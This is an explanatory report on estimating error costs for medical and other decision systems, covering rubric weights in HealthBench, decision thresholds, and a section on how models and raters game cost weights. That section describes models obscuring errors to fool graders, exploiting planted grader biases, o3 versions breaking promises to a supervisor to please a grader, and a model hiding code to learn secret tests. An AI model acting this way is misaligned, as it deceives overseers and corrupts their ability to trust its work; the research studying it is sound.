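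Operators sometimes withhold corrections deliberately. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) found that the timing of interventions strongly affected training, and it sets rules for when to intervene. The operator controls the first three to five attempts completely, then lets the robot explore even after a severe deviation, and steps in early only if such deviations recur. A developer who later used the intervention logs to estimate the cost of errors would find some of the worst deviations uncorrected.

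A robot that learns only to avoid corrections can avoid them without doing its job. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) trained a simulated spacecraft whose supervisor stopped it whenever it descended too fast near the ground. With RLIF, which penalizes only interventions, the spacecraft learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. With their own method, which adds a penalty for moving away from an earlier policy that already contained some information about how to land, it did land. The method also worked with delayed interventions, which made RLIF worse. But when they started from a policy that contained no information beyond the interventions, the method's success rate stayed near 50%. The supervisors in these tests were all simulated.

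Developers can instead model the decision to step in. MILE, a method by Korkmaz and Bıyık, predicts both when a person will intervene and what they will do. According to a project page from the University of Southern California (USC), it reached 80% success at fitting a block through the right hole after four rounds, using only interventions. To estimate costs, developers would also need to know how often supervisors miss each kind of error, which they could measure by having a second person review a random sample of uncorrected cases. Dividing the recorded cost of the misread dose by its 20% correction rate recovers the true cost of 50. However, if supervisors catch some kind of error only 1% of the time, each correction stands for a hundred cases, and the estimate becomes very noisy. If they never catch it, no corrections are recorded and its cost can't be estimated this way.

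Even a perfect supervisor's interventions don't reveal how much harm an error would have caused, because they prevent that harm. When a driver brakes in time, the log contains the same few seconds of braking whether the car was about to hit a traffic cone or a child.

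## Estimating costs and the price of getting them wrong

A successful intervention prevents the harm that would have shown how bad a mistake was, so developers usually have to estimate the cost of errors from other sources. They can look up recorded losses, ask experts to rate severity, ask people which trade-offs they would accept, or use the points in a grading rubric.

### Recorded losses and severity ratings

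Money is the easiest cost to record, but even a bank's accounts don't record every cost. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the machine-learning library scikit-learn, uses card fraud as an example. Accepting a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, and accepting a legitimate one earns 2% of it. The other two figures are assumptions that refusing a legitimate payment costs €5 and refusing a fraudulent one is worth €50. The bank should then refuse a €20 payment if the probability of fraud is above 7%. If stopping a fraud is worth nothing beyond the money saved, the threshold rises to 21%. For a €1,000 payment, the same change raises the threshold only from 2.3% to 2.4%.

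Experts can rate harms that have no price. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, sorts errors into critical, major, moderate and minor. These labels rank the errors, but a cost matrix must also specify how many minor errors are as bad as one critical error.

*WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, uses points instead. An answer earns 6 points for passing one safety criterion and loses 5 for failing it, while failing a formatting criterion loses only 1. The stated aim is to keep a dangerous answer from scoring well just because its format is good. But total scores range from −58 to 92, so failing that safety criterion instead of passing it lowers the final score by only 11/150, or about 7 percentage points. An answer that met every other criterion would still score 93%.

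### Asking people for a threshold

People may find it easier to say when they would act than to put a number on harm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one aggressive prostate cancer. This means the doctor would order a biopsy when the risk of such a cancer is at least 10%. At that threshold, the doctor accepts nine needless biopsies for each cancer found, and so treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a needless biopsy.

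The right risk threshold for acting depends on the patient and the treatment. A doctor might choose a lower threshold for a patient with young children than for an older patient who dislikes invasive procedures. Vickers and colleagues also describe a drug that lowers the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1% chance of a serious side effect. If both harms are equally bad, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If a better drug lowers the risk by a fifth with the same chance of a side effect, the threshold falls to 5%. A cost ratio elicited for the old drug would therefore be wrong for the new one.

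Asking a doctor to choose the better of two decisions for one patient doesn't show how serious a mistake would be compared with mistakes on other patients. A doctor may say that a patient with a heart attack should go to hospital rather than wait, but this doesn't tell us how the harm of waiting compares with that of a needless trip for someone else. *Agnostic learning with unknown utilities* (Bhatia, Bartlett and colleagues, 2021) proves that such comparisons aren't enough when no available model can make the best decision in every case. Any model will then make some mistakes, so training it requires information about which ones matter most. Questions that compare decisions across several patients at once can supply this information.

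### HealthBench's points

OpenAI's HealthBench is a large example of expert-assigned weights. It tests models on 5,000 health conversations, and according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Physicians gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for undesirable behaviour. GPT-4.1 then judges which criteria an answer meets. The score is the sum of the points for those criteria, divided by the sum of all the positive points available.

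*OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinician whose patient with haemophilia is still bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure.

| Criterion | Points | Met by the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Says to call for emergency help in the first one or two sentences | +10 | No |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes |
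| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes |
| Recommends clotting factor with a specific dose | +8 | No |

The answer gets 7 − 10 = −3 points out of 25, or −0.12. Leaving out the call for help counts twice, so adding it at the start would have raised the total by 20 points, which makes it almost three times as important as mentioning fluids.

The scale can't express very large cost ratios. If the points are whole numbers, as in the published examples, one criterion can count at most ten times as much as another. Good content can also make up for a dangerous mistake. An answer that earns all 60 positive points on a longer rubric but loses 10 for a fatal error still scores 83%. *ClinConsensus* limits this by giving no credit to answers that meet too few criteria, though that rule treats dangerous omissions the same as any others.

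Some of the weights are hard to explain as measures of harm. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces criteria for a user whose neck hurts from leaning over a phone. Advice to text less and call more earns 6 points, while failing to recommend professional help if numbness develops or weakness worsens loses 5. The physician may have been scoring how well an answer meets the user's request rather than how much harm it prevents. *GAPS* (2025) makes the related criticism that people weighted HealthBench's criteria without a transparent reason for ranking one above another.

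Physicians also disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, who disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", two people labelling at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, so the physicians' agreement on 77.5% of cases is less impressive than it sounds. They disagreed on 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, where a wrong judgement is likely to matter most.

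Missing information seems to explain some of the disagreement among physicians. They disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, so removing a few harsh graders would hardly reduce the disagreement.

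GPT-4.1 agrees with physicians about as well as they agree with each other. In a sample of 3,000 examples, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) measured agreement of 0.707 between the model and physicians and 0.681 among physicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither figure shows whether two physicians would give a criterion the same number of points, because the graders judged only whether answers met the criterion.

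*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) examined the weights in expert-written rubrics for office work and computer tasks. GPT-5.5 simulated a panel of five experts to judge which criteria were essential. In 10 of the 48 rubrics the researchers could score, the less essential criteria tended to have the larger weights. The average correlation between weight and importance was only 0.195. A human panel might have judged differently, and a criterion can be essential to a task without preventing much harm. But when the researchers moved points from essential criteria to others, 16 of their 17 other quality measures didn't change, so reviewing a rubric's wording is unlikely to reveal that its weights are wrong.

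### Training on weighted rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) based the reward for reinforcement learning on a rubric. A language model wrote criteria for each question and labeled each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The researchers gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that an answer satisfied. In a second version, a judge model saw the whole rubric and gave one overall rating, which worked better than using the fixed weights.

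The importance labels made little difference. On 1,000 HealthBench conversations, a model trained without them scored 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for one trained with them. Using only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. This is only weak evidence against cost weights, because the largest weight was just 3.3 times the smallest and a language model had chosen the labels.

Other results are similarly modest. *RUBAS* (2026) trained three models to act more safely as agents. One fixed set of weights gave safety scores 0.1 to 3.0 points higher than weights a judge model chose for each task. *MetaRubric* (2026) changed both the wording and the weights of criteria during training. Freezing both lowered accuracy on the hardest HealthBench questions by 3.17 points, but the wording mattered more than the weights.

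The handling of penalties can change what a model learns. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) turns each penalty into credit for avoiding the bad behaviour. The haemophilia answer then gets 7 of 35 points, or 0.20, instead of −0.12. If S is the original point total, P the sum of the positive points and N the total size of the penalties, the new score is

(S + N)/(P + N)

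For any one question, N and P are fixed, so the answers stay in the same order and the gaps between their scores all shrink by the same factor. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so it would calculate the same advantages from either score. However, raising negative scores to 0, as Ravichandran and colleagues do when they evaluate answers, would give answers with −3 and −10 points the same reward, so training would not favor the less harmful one.

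### The extra cost of a wrong ratio

Suppose the true costs of errors imply a decision threshold of c, but a hospital assigns different costs and so uses a different threshold. As with a misreported probability, the mistake costs something only if it changes the decision, which happens when a patient's true risk q lies between the two thresholds. The extra cost is the difference between the expected costs of the two options:

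|(1 − q) C_FP − q C_FN| = |C_FP − q (C_FP + C_FN)|

Because c = C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), this equals

|q − c| (C_FP + C_FN)

The costs in this formula are the true ones. The assigned figures affect only which patients fall between the thresholds.

Suppose a missed emergency is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, but the hospital uses a ratio of 99 to 1. It then sets its risk threshold at 1% instead of 10%. Sending in a patient with a 5% risk does an average harm of 0.95 false alarms, while telling them to wait would do 0.05 × 9 = 0.45. The difference is 0.5 false alarms, which matches the formula's 0.05 × 10. If the hospital sends in 300 such patients, it causes 285 needless trips to catch 15 emergencies, and the total harm is 150 false alarms greater than if it had told them all to wait.

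The opposite mistake is worse. If the true ratio is 99 to 1 and the hospital uses 9 to 1, it tells the same patient to wait, and the extra cost equals that of 4 false alarms (0.04 × 100). If patients' risks are spread evenly between 1% and 10%, the total extra cost is ten times as high as for the first mistake.

Small errors in the ratio do little harm because they change decisions for only a few patients, whose risks are close to the right threshold. If patients' risks are evenly spread, the total extra cost grows with the square of the distance between the threshold used and the right one. Using 12 to 1 when the true ratio is 9 to 1 lowers the threshold from 10% to 7.7%, which adds about a fifteenth as much cost as using 99 to 1. Experts therefore don't need to agree on an exact figure, but a tenfold error can be serious.

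### Costs that differ from case to case

When costs vary, developers may have to predict both the probability of an event and its cost. *Learning and Making Decisions When Costs and Probabilities Are Both Unknown* (Zadrozny and Elkan, 2001) tested methods for this on data from a charity's mailings. Each letter cost $0.68, so it was worth sending only if the probability of a donation multiplied by its likely size was more than $0.68.

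The charity has donation amounts only for people who gave, and those people may not be typical. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 20% chance of giving $5, and another 1,000 each have a 2% chance of giving $50. A letter to anyone in either group brings in $1 on average. The charity would expect to record 200 gifts of $5 and 20 of $50, which average $9.09. If it uses this average for everyone, a letter to someone in the second group seems to be worth only 0.02 × $9.09, or $0.18. That is less than the $0.68 cost of a letter, so the charity stops writing to that group and loses an average of $0.32 per person in profit.

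Zadrozny and Elkan's solution builds on the economist James Heckman's work on unrepresentative samples. Heckman's method first estimates each person's chance of appearing in the records, which here means donating, and then uses a term based on that chance to help predict the amount. Zadrozny and Elkan report that their methods did better on the charity data than MetaCost and all other known methods. A hospital could face the same problem if it learned the extent of the harm from a missed emergency only when the patient came back.

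Errors in costs and probabilities can also compound. The threshold rule amounts to acting when

[q/(1 − q)] × [C_FN/C_FP] > 1

so the two errors multiply. Suppose the true cost ratio is 99 to 1, the hospital assigns 33 to 1, and its model reports a third of the true odds. The system then acts as though the ratio were 11 to 1. A patient with a 5% risk would still go to hospital if only one of these mistakes were present, but with both, the system advises waiting.

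Errors in opposite directions can cancel, which makes them hard to find. An example in the scikit-learn guide uses the German loan data, whose cost matrix sets the ratio of error costs at 5 to 1. The theoretical threshold is therefore 1/6, or 17% (the guide gives 1/5, which is the ratio of the costs). Trying many thresholds led to one of 2%, which gave a cost of 134 on test data, down from 232 at the default threshold of 50%. If the probabilities were calibrated, a 2% threshold would imply a ratio of 49 to 1. Here it more likely compensates for poor probability estimates, so it is weak evidence of how the lender views the costs.

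### Choosing when the costs are uncertain

In *Learning when data sets are imbalanced*, Maloof (2003) found that resampling, moving the threshold and changing the cost matrix all produced classifiers on the same ROC curve, which plots the share of positive cases caught against the rate of false alarms. The costs determine which point on the curve to use.

Decision curves show how much that choice matters. They plot a model's net benefit against the threshold t:

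true positives/n − (false positives/n) × t/(1 − t)

where n is the number of patients. In the example of Vickers and colleagues, 100 of every 1,000 men have an aggressive cancer. A test catches 40 of them and wrongly flags 90 others. At a threshold of 10%, each false positive counts as a ninth of a cancer found, so the net benefit is 40 − 10 = 30 cancers per 1,000 men. Biopsying everyone has a net benefit of 100 − 900/9 = 0. At 5%, the test's figure is 35 and that for biopsying everyone is 53, so the test is no longer worth using. Their prediction model, however, beats the alternatives at every threshold from about 3% to 20%. The doctors can adopt it if they agree that a miss is between 4 and 32 times as bad as a needless biopsy.

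Cost curves, which Drummond and Holte developed, also allow for changes in how common the disease is. If π is the share of people who have it, the horizontal axis is

x = πC_FN / [πC_FN + (1 − π)C_FP]

and the height of the line is x times the miss rate plus (1 − x) times the false-alarm rate. The test above misses 60% of cancers and flags 10% of healthy men, so its line is 0.6x + 0.1(1 − x). Biopsying everyone gives 1 − x, and biopsying no one gives x. The test has the lowest line for x between 0.2 and 0.6. With a tenth of men affected, that means a cost ratio between 2.25 and 13.5.

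A range of costs can also guide individual decisions. If a hospital knows only that the ratio is between 9 to 1 and 99 to 1, it should send in every patient with a risk above 10% and let those below 1% wait. For patients in between, the right decision depends on the exact ratio, so the hospital could ask a nurse to look at them or choose a compromise threshold.

One compromise is minimax regret, which makes the largest possible extra cost as small as possible. If a false alarm costs 1 and a miss costs either 9 or 99, sending in a patient with a risk of q costs up to 1 − 10q more than necessary, and waiting costs up to 100q − 1 more. These are equal at q = 2/110, or about 1.8%, which is the threshold for a cost ratio of 54 to 1, halfway between 9 and 99. A hospital that thinks the two costs of a miss are equally likely and wants the lowest average cost should use the same threshold. Averaging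 the thresholds of 1% and 10% would give 5.5%, which is far too high.

The result depends on which cost is uncertain. If a miss is known to cost 99 and a false alarm costs either 1 or 11, the ratio is again 99 to 1 or 9 to 1, but the same method gives a threshold of 5.7%. A stricter version of minimax minimizes the largest total cost instead of the largest extra cost. When the cost of a miss is uncertain, this version always uses the highest estimate, so one expert who deliberately exaggerates can set the threshold for everyone.

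A team that wants a single number can average performance over a range of thresholds, as proper scoring rules do over all of them. With thresholds spread evenly between 5% and 20%, the average net benefit is 27 per 1,000 men for the test and −31 for biopsying everyone. These averages don't show that biopsying everyone is better at thresholds below 6.9%. *To Do or Not to Do* (Olaya, Verbeke and colleagues, 2021) instead averages the profit from a treatment, such as offering customers a discount, over every possible share of people treated. Because the costs stay fixed, this average measures how sensitive profit is to the cut-off, not to a mistaken cost.

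### Harm weights and medical images

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) tests how much harm weights matter when a hospital accepts some of a model's answers without review. Five open models answered questions about medical images, and several methods estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers sorted question types into tiers of low, moderate and high harm, and compared equal weights with weights in the ratios 1:2:4 and 1:3:9. They then calculated the largest weighted share of answers a hospital could accept while keeping the weighted error rate at or below 20%.

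The table shows this coverage for SLAKE, a set of questions about scans and X-rays.

| Confidence method | Equal weights | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BICR (trained on the model's internal states) | 34.6% | 24.6% | 19.9% |
| P(True) (asks the model whether its answer is right) | 29.5% | 20.9% | 16.3% |
| Average token probability | 25.1% | 15.6% | 12.1% |
| InternalInspector (trained on internal states) | 23.8% | 16.5% | 13.3% |
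| Average token uncertainty | 22.2% | 15.2% | 11.8% |

The steepest weights only swapped the third and fourth methods in the ranking, but they cut coverage roughly in half. A hospital could have ignored harm when choosing a method and still picked BICR. But if it had planned with the equal-weight coverage figure, it would have far overestimated how much review work it could remove.

Part of the drop comes from how the researchers counted coverage. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of the dataset but only 5.3% of the answers that BICR accepted under equal weights. Applying the steepest weights to those same answers lowers coverage from 34.6% to about 28%. The rest of the drop, to 19.9%, comes from the stricter cut-off needed to keep the weighted error rate at 20%.

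Weighting by harm can raise coverage as well as lower it. On GMAI-MMBench, a larger set of medical image questions, BICR's coverage rose from 4.5% to 7.7% under the steepest weights. The models were right on 50.4% of the high-harm questions there and 38.1% of the low-harm ones, whereas on SLAKE the figures were 43.3% and 79.3%. A hospital therefore can't predict whether coverage will rise or fall without checking accuracy on its own high-harm cases.

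These coverage figures are upper limits, because the researchers chose each cut-off using the same answers on which they measured coverage. A language model drafted the harm tiers and the researchers reviewed them, but no clinician validated them. The tiers also apply to types of question, so a slightly wrong diagnosis counts the same as a fatally wrong one.

*BankerToolBench* (2026) found similarly stable rankings in a very different field, investment banking. Changing the weights of its grading criteria, including tripling one category at a time, moved no model by more than one place. But its original weights ran only from 1 to 10, so the test gives little evidence of whether rankings would stay stable if some mistakes cost a thousand times as much as others.

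## How cost weights are gamed by models and raters

Training a model on a faulty cost figure changes which errors it makes, and it tends to make more of those assigned a low cost. This makes the extra cost hard to calculate. The calculation is easier when a hospital picks the wrong threshold for a finished classifier, because its patients' risks stay the same. The people who supply the cost figures can also adapt, by reporting whatever gets them the result they want.

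### How errors move to where they cost less

Suppose an assistant answers questions about medicines under a length limit, so writing more about doses leaves less room for drug interactions. A wrong dose causes 10 units of harm, and a missed interaction causes 20. The severity grader correctly scores a wrong dose at 10 but scores a missed interaction at only 2, perhaps because the people who labelled its training data never saw what happened to the patients. The table gives errors per 1,000 answers for three versions of the assistant.

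| Version | Wrong doses | Missed interactions | Harm by the grader's scores | True harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20 | 20 | 240 | 600 |
| Trained on the grader's scores | 10 | 40 | 180 | 900 |
| Trained on the true costs | 25 | 16 | 282 | 570 |

Before training, the grader underestimates the total harm by 360, but this error hasn't affected any answer yet. Training on the grader's scores then cuts the graded harm by a quarter but raises the true harm by half. A developer who watches only the scores sees steady improvement, and would reject the version trained on the true costs as the worst of the three. This can happen even if the model has no information about the grader, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

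The faulty scores do damage only when avoiding one kind of error means making more of the other. If the assistant could avoid both, training on them would still teach it to do so, because the scores penalize missed interactions.

### Misweighting in simulated environments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, provide early evidence of how faulty rewards affect agents as they become more capable. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated environments: road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each one, mainly varying the size of the model, and also scored the agents on the true reward. In five of the nine cases, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable, and in four of those five it fell abruptly.

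One of the traffic rewards, for example, was given for high average speed instead of short commutes. Small models learned to merge onto the motorway with little disruption, but larger models stopped their car on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic fast and left the car's passengers stuck.

That reward measured the wrong thing. A wrong cost figure is closer to misweighting, which means pursuing the right goals but giving them the wrong relative importance. Four of the nine rewards were misweighted.

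| Environment | What the reward underweighted | True reward as models grew |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration | No fall |
| Traffic | Lane changes | Abrupt fall |
| COVID response | Harm to health | No fall |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement | No fall |

Misweighting therefore caused a fall in one case out of four, compared with four out of five for the other mistakes. These are too few cases to show that misweighting is generally safer, especially since the result must depend on how wrong the weights are. The Riverraid result also depends on how capability is measured. When Pan and colleagues kept the model the same and trained it for longer, the true reward rose at first and then fell.

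One of the researchers also judged 7 of 10 traffic agents trained with misweighted rewards on the merging road problematic, and 9 of 12 at a bottleneck. The labels are relative to the other agents and leave out ambiguous cases, so they don't contradict the table, but they show that agents can do badly without a clear downward trend. In most of the environments, the faulty reward and the true one were strongly correlated, so a developer can't conclude that severity scores are safe to train on just because they roughly track real harm.

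### Why large weights reward fooling the grader

A model can also lower its graded harm by making an error harder to notice. Suppose a model can leave an error in plain view, obscure it or fix it. Obscuring it takes extra text that costs 3 points of other reward, and the grader still catches 10% of obscured errors. Fixing it costs 8 points, because the model has to leave out something useful. If the penalty for an error that the grader notices is w, the average losses are

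plain view: w

obscured: 3 + 0.1w

fixed: 8

At a penalty of 2, the model loses the fewest points by leaving the error visible. At 20, obscuring the error loses 5 points and fixing it loses 8, so training favours obscuring it. At 99, obscuring it loses 12.9 points, and fixing it becomes the best choice. But if the grader catches only 2% of obscured errors, obscuring is still the best choice at 99, and the penalty would have to exceed 250 before fixing did better. If the model doesn't know how to fix the error, obscuring it is better than leaving it visible at any penalty above about 3. A larger weight therefore helps only if the grader catches enough obscured errors, and a moderate increase can lead the model to hide errors it would otherwise have left visible.

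*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* measured how much false credit a model can collect. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with weighted criteria. In each training run, one language model graded the answers, and three stronger ones checked those grades afterwards. On the untrained model's medical answers, 10.3% of the judgements by GPT-4o-mini, the weaker of the two training graders, were wrong passes. Such mistakes made up a growing share of the credit the model gained in training. All three checkers rejected 39% of the newly earned credit, weighted by points, early on and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to how accurate it will be once a model trains against it.

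In about a third of the cases where a criterion was wrongly marked as met, the criterion had several requirements and the answer met only some of them. For example, if a medical criterion requires both a dose and a warning about kidney disease, an answer that gives only the dose might get full points despite omitting the warning that prevents harm.

A stronger grader doesn't help with harms that the rubric leaves out. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* found that training with the stronger grader made answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of grader errors, reports that AI judges not shown the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Every criterion in these datasets had a positive weight, and many gave points just for including certain content, so a longer answer could earn more points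 even if it added false statements that no criterion covered. This is like setting the cost of one kind of error to zero in the medicines example. However, the link between longer answers and lower quality is only a correlation.

Models can take a while to start exploiting a grader's biases. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed that plants known biases in a grader so that researchers can see when a model starts to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* summarizes experiments in which models exploited six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps, so a trial run of 50 steps would have missed all six. The models took longer to exploit biases that had less to do with the task.

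### Empty answers and harm below a cut-off

A model can collect points by padding an answer, and can sometimes do so by saying nothing useful. The penalty didn't apply to the invalid answers with 0% confidence in Damani and colleagues' toy task, or to the simulated spacecraft that never landed.

Models can also exploit cut-offs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a grader compresses many qualities into one score, so outputs of very different value can receive the same reward. Training then favours whichever is easiest to produce. Suppose a grader penalizes severity above 5 and ignores anything lower. Answers at 0 and 4.9 then both go unpenalized, and if more detail makes an answer both more helpful and more dangerous, the reward is highest just below the cut-off. This pattern remains a prediction because the rubric experiments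 looked for wrongly credited criteria and did not test for it. Developers could check for it by plotting severity scores before and after training to see whether more answers fall just below 5.

### Models that act on what the grader rewards

Trial and error can explain the gaming described so far. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests for reward-seeking, in which a model's behaviour depends on what it has learned about its grader. Reward-seeking is hard to detect in ordinary use because a model that aims for high grades behaves the same as one that aims to do what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

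The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore created a conflict by training one copy of a model on invented documents stating that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed for its task.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards finishing" | Broke the promise when the grader "rewards honesty" |
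|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version was far more sensitive to the grader's supposed preferences, and a second test, in which a model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The grader's preferences also came to influence coding style choices more during training, while responses to conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed little. Training a model to cheat on software tests strengthened the effect. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

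If a model games its cost weights, how careful it is about an error depends on what it has learned about the cost assigned to that error. A developer who finds that the grader sets too low a cost on missed interactions can correct the figure and retrain, but the model may then be careful about interactions only where it expects to be graded. That would be worse than an ordinary misestimate, which correcting the figure can fix.

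The evidence for this is still indirect. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of o3 without safety training, from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks. Their documents changed which goal the grader rewarded, but not how heavily it penalized different harms. Newer models do show similar behaviour, though. Højmark and colleagues cite an evaluation by METR, a testing organization, in which GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a secret set of tests.

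### Raters who overstate severity

Raters can also influence the result by misreporting severity. Suppose five reviewers score an error from 0 to 10 and training uses the average. Four of them give it 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the fifth thinks it deserves a 6. If the fifth reviewer reports 6, the average is 3.2. Reporting 10 raises it to 4.0, which is closer to 6, so a reviewer may be sincere about the danger and still have a reason to exaggerate. Once others do the same, the scores drift towards 0 and 10 and no longer measure severity.

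Weights based on strength of preference have the same weakness. If the strongest votes count three times as much as the weakest, a quarter of the raters can cancel out the other three-quarters by always choosing the strongest level while the others choose the weakest.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences even when they only compare answers. Adapted to a medical assistant, their example has one rater who cares only about brevity and another who cares only about safety warnings. Answer A scores 0.5 on both, and answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warnings. With honest reports, A is worth 1 in total and B 0.75, so training favours A. If the first rater answers as though warnings did as much harm as brevity does good, A's reported total drops to 0.5 and training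 favours B. The first rater's benefit then rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

In a harsher example, a single rater destroys almost all the benefit to everyone else. Each of the other raters cares moderately about one feature of the answers. The strategic rater slightly prefers a different answer and claims to care enormously about a feature of it that matters to nobody, and this extreme report outweighs the many moderate ones.

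A training method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average benefit, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that is at most a tenth, however many comparisons they make. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which states that a strategyproof rule must follow one fixed voter, choose between two fixed options, or pick at random among such rules. A rule that follows one voter can ignore everybody else's interests, and a rule with two fixed options can miss an answer that everybody would prefer.

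Their own method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, accepts a weaker guarantee in return for better policies. It estimates each rater's weights separately, takes the median weight for each feature, and chooses the policy with the best result under the least favourable plausible estimates. In the example with five reviewers, the median is 3 whether the fifth reports 6 or 10. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the limits are

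gain from misreporting: κ√(d/n)

loss of average benefit: √(d/k) + κ\*k√(d/n)

where d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater. The factors κ and κ\* are smaller when a rater's comparisons cover the relevant policies well. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain from misreporting. Adding raters shrinks the first part of the loss but increases the second, so with four times as many raters, each would have to make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second part unchanged.

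The guarantee is a poor fit for error costs because it assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently. In that case, the best policy pushes each feature as far as it will go in the direction the median rater wants, and only the sign of each weight matters. Cost weights matter when reducing one error increases another, as when fewer wrong doses mean more missed drug interactions. Taking the median also disregards a lone pharmacist who spots a danger the other raters miss. The work is theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real raters exaggerate.

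### Capping weights and discounting uncertain scores

One remedy for gaming is to cap how much any single criterion can change the score. In the earlier example, capping the penalty at 2 removes the model's incentive to obscure an error, but the model then leaves the error in place. That may still be an improvement if a pharmacist reads the answer afterwards, since a visible error is easier to catch. Capping also distorts the cost ratio. For example, reducing the ratio from 99 to 1 down to 10 to 1 raises the decision threshold from 1% to about 9%.

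Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the closest experimental evidence in *Rubric Dropout*. They removed a random 30% or 50% of the criteria from the reward at each training step so that a model couldn't rely on the same shortcut every time. Without this change, an 8-billion-parameter model's score on difficult medical questions kept rising to 72% according to the grader used in training, but peaked at 31.2% and then declined according to a stronger judge not used in training. Dropping criteria raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training by up to 3 points on medical questions and 7 on science questions.

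Dropping criteria helped only partly. On the science questions, the 8-billion-parameter model still lost 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 without the remedy. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most did worse than no remedy. Each criterion also keeps roughly its usual influence on average over many steps, so dropping criteria doesn't quite act as a cap. With half the criteria missing at any time, one about a fatal error would be absent from about half the steps.

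Discounting uncertain rewards is another option. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026), an agent divides the estimated value of each action by

1 + cU

where U combines disagreement among several value estimates with disagreement among raters, and c sets the strength of the discount. In a small grid world with tempting but undesirable squares, this cut visits to those squares by 93.6% compared with a standard agent. The average reward also fell, from about 166 to 1.23. Most of that loss is the reward from the traps, which the agent was right to give up. But reaching the goal was worth 10 by itself, so the agent probably often failed to get there. The raters in the experiment were simulated.

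The method relies on raters disagreeing where the reward is wrong. In the medicines example, raters who all underrate missed interactions would agree with one another, and the discount would do nothing. The discount can also backfire when values are negative. Suppose one action is known to have a value of −30 and another has an estimated value of −99, but raters disagree so much about the second that the agent divides its value by 5. The second action then scores −19.8, so the agent chooses it even though it is more harmful. Singha proves that greater uncertainty lowers an action's score only when its value is positive. Subtracting the uncertainty would avoid the reversal, but Singha rejects that approach because it can wipe out the reward.

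### Audits and costs kept outside training

Comparing a grader's scores with what happened to patients would directly reveal the interactions the grader underrated. The sample has to come from the trained model, because training changes where the errors occur, and it has to be large enough to include rare disasters. Some harms take months to appear, and someone then has to connect them to the advice.

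The available evidence comes from audits of training runs and agents' behaviour, without follow-up of real outcomes. *Checking the Checkers* reports that an auditing agent with no access to the grader flagged all six runs where a model had exploited a planted bias. Pan and colleagues compared agents' actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On the two sets with misweighted traffic rewards, their main measure ranked a problematic agent as more suspicious than an acceptable one 81% and 89% of the time. For agents that ignored the political cost of COVID rules, the figure was 45%, no better than chance. Each set contained only 10 to 23 agents.

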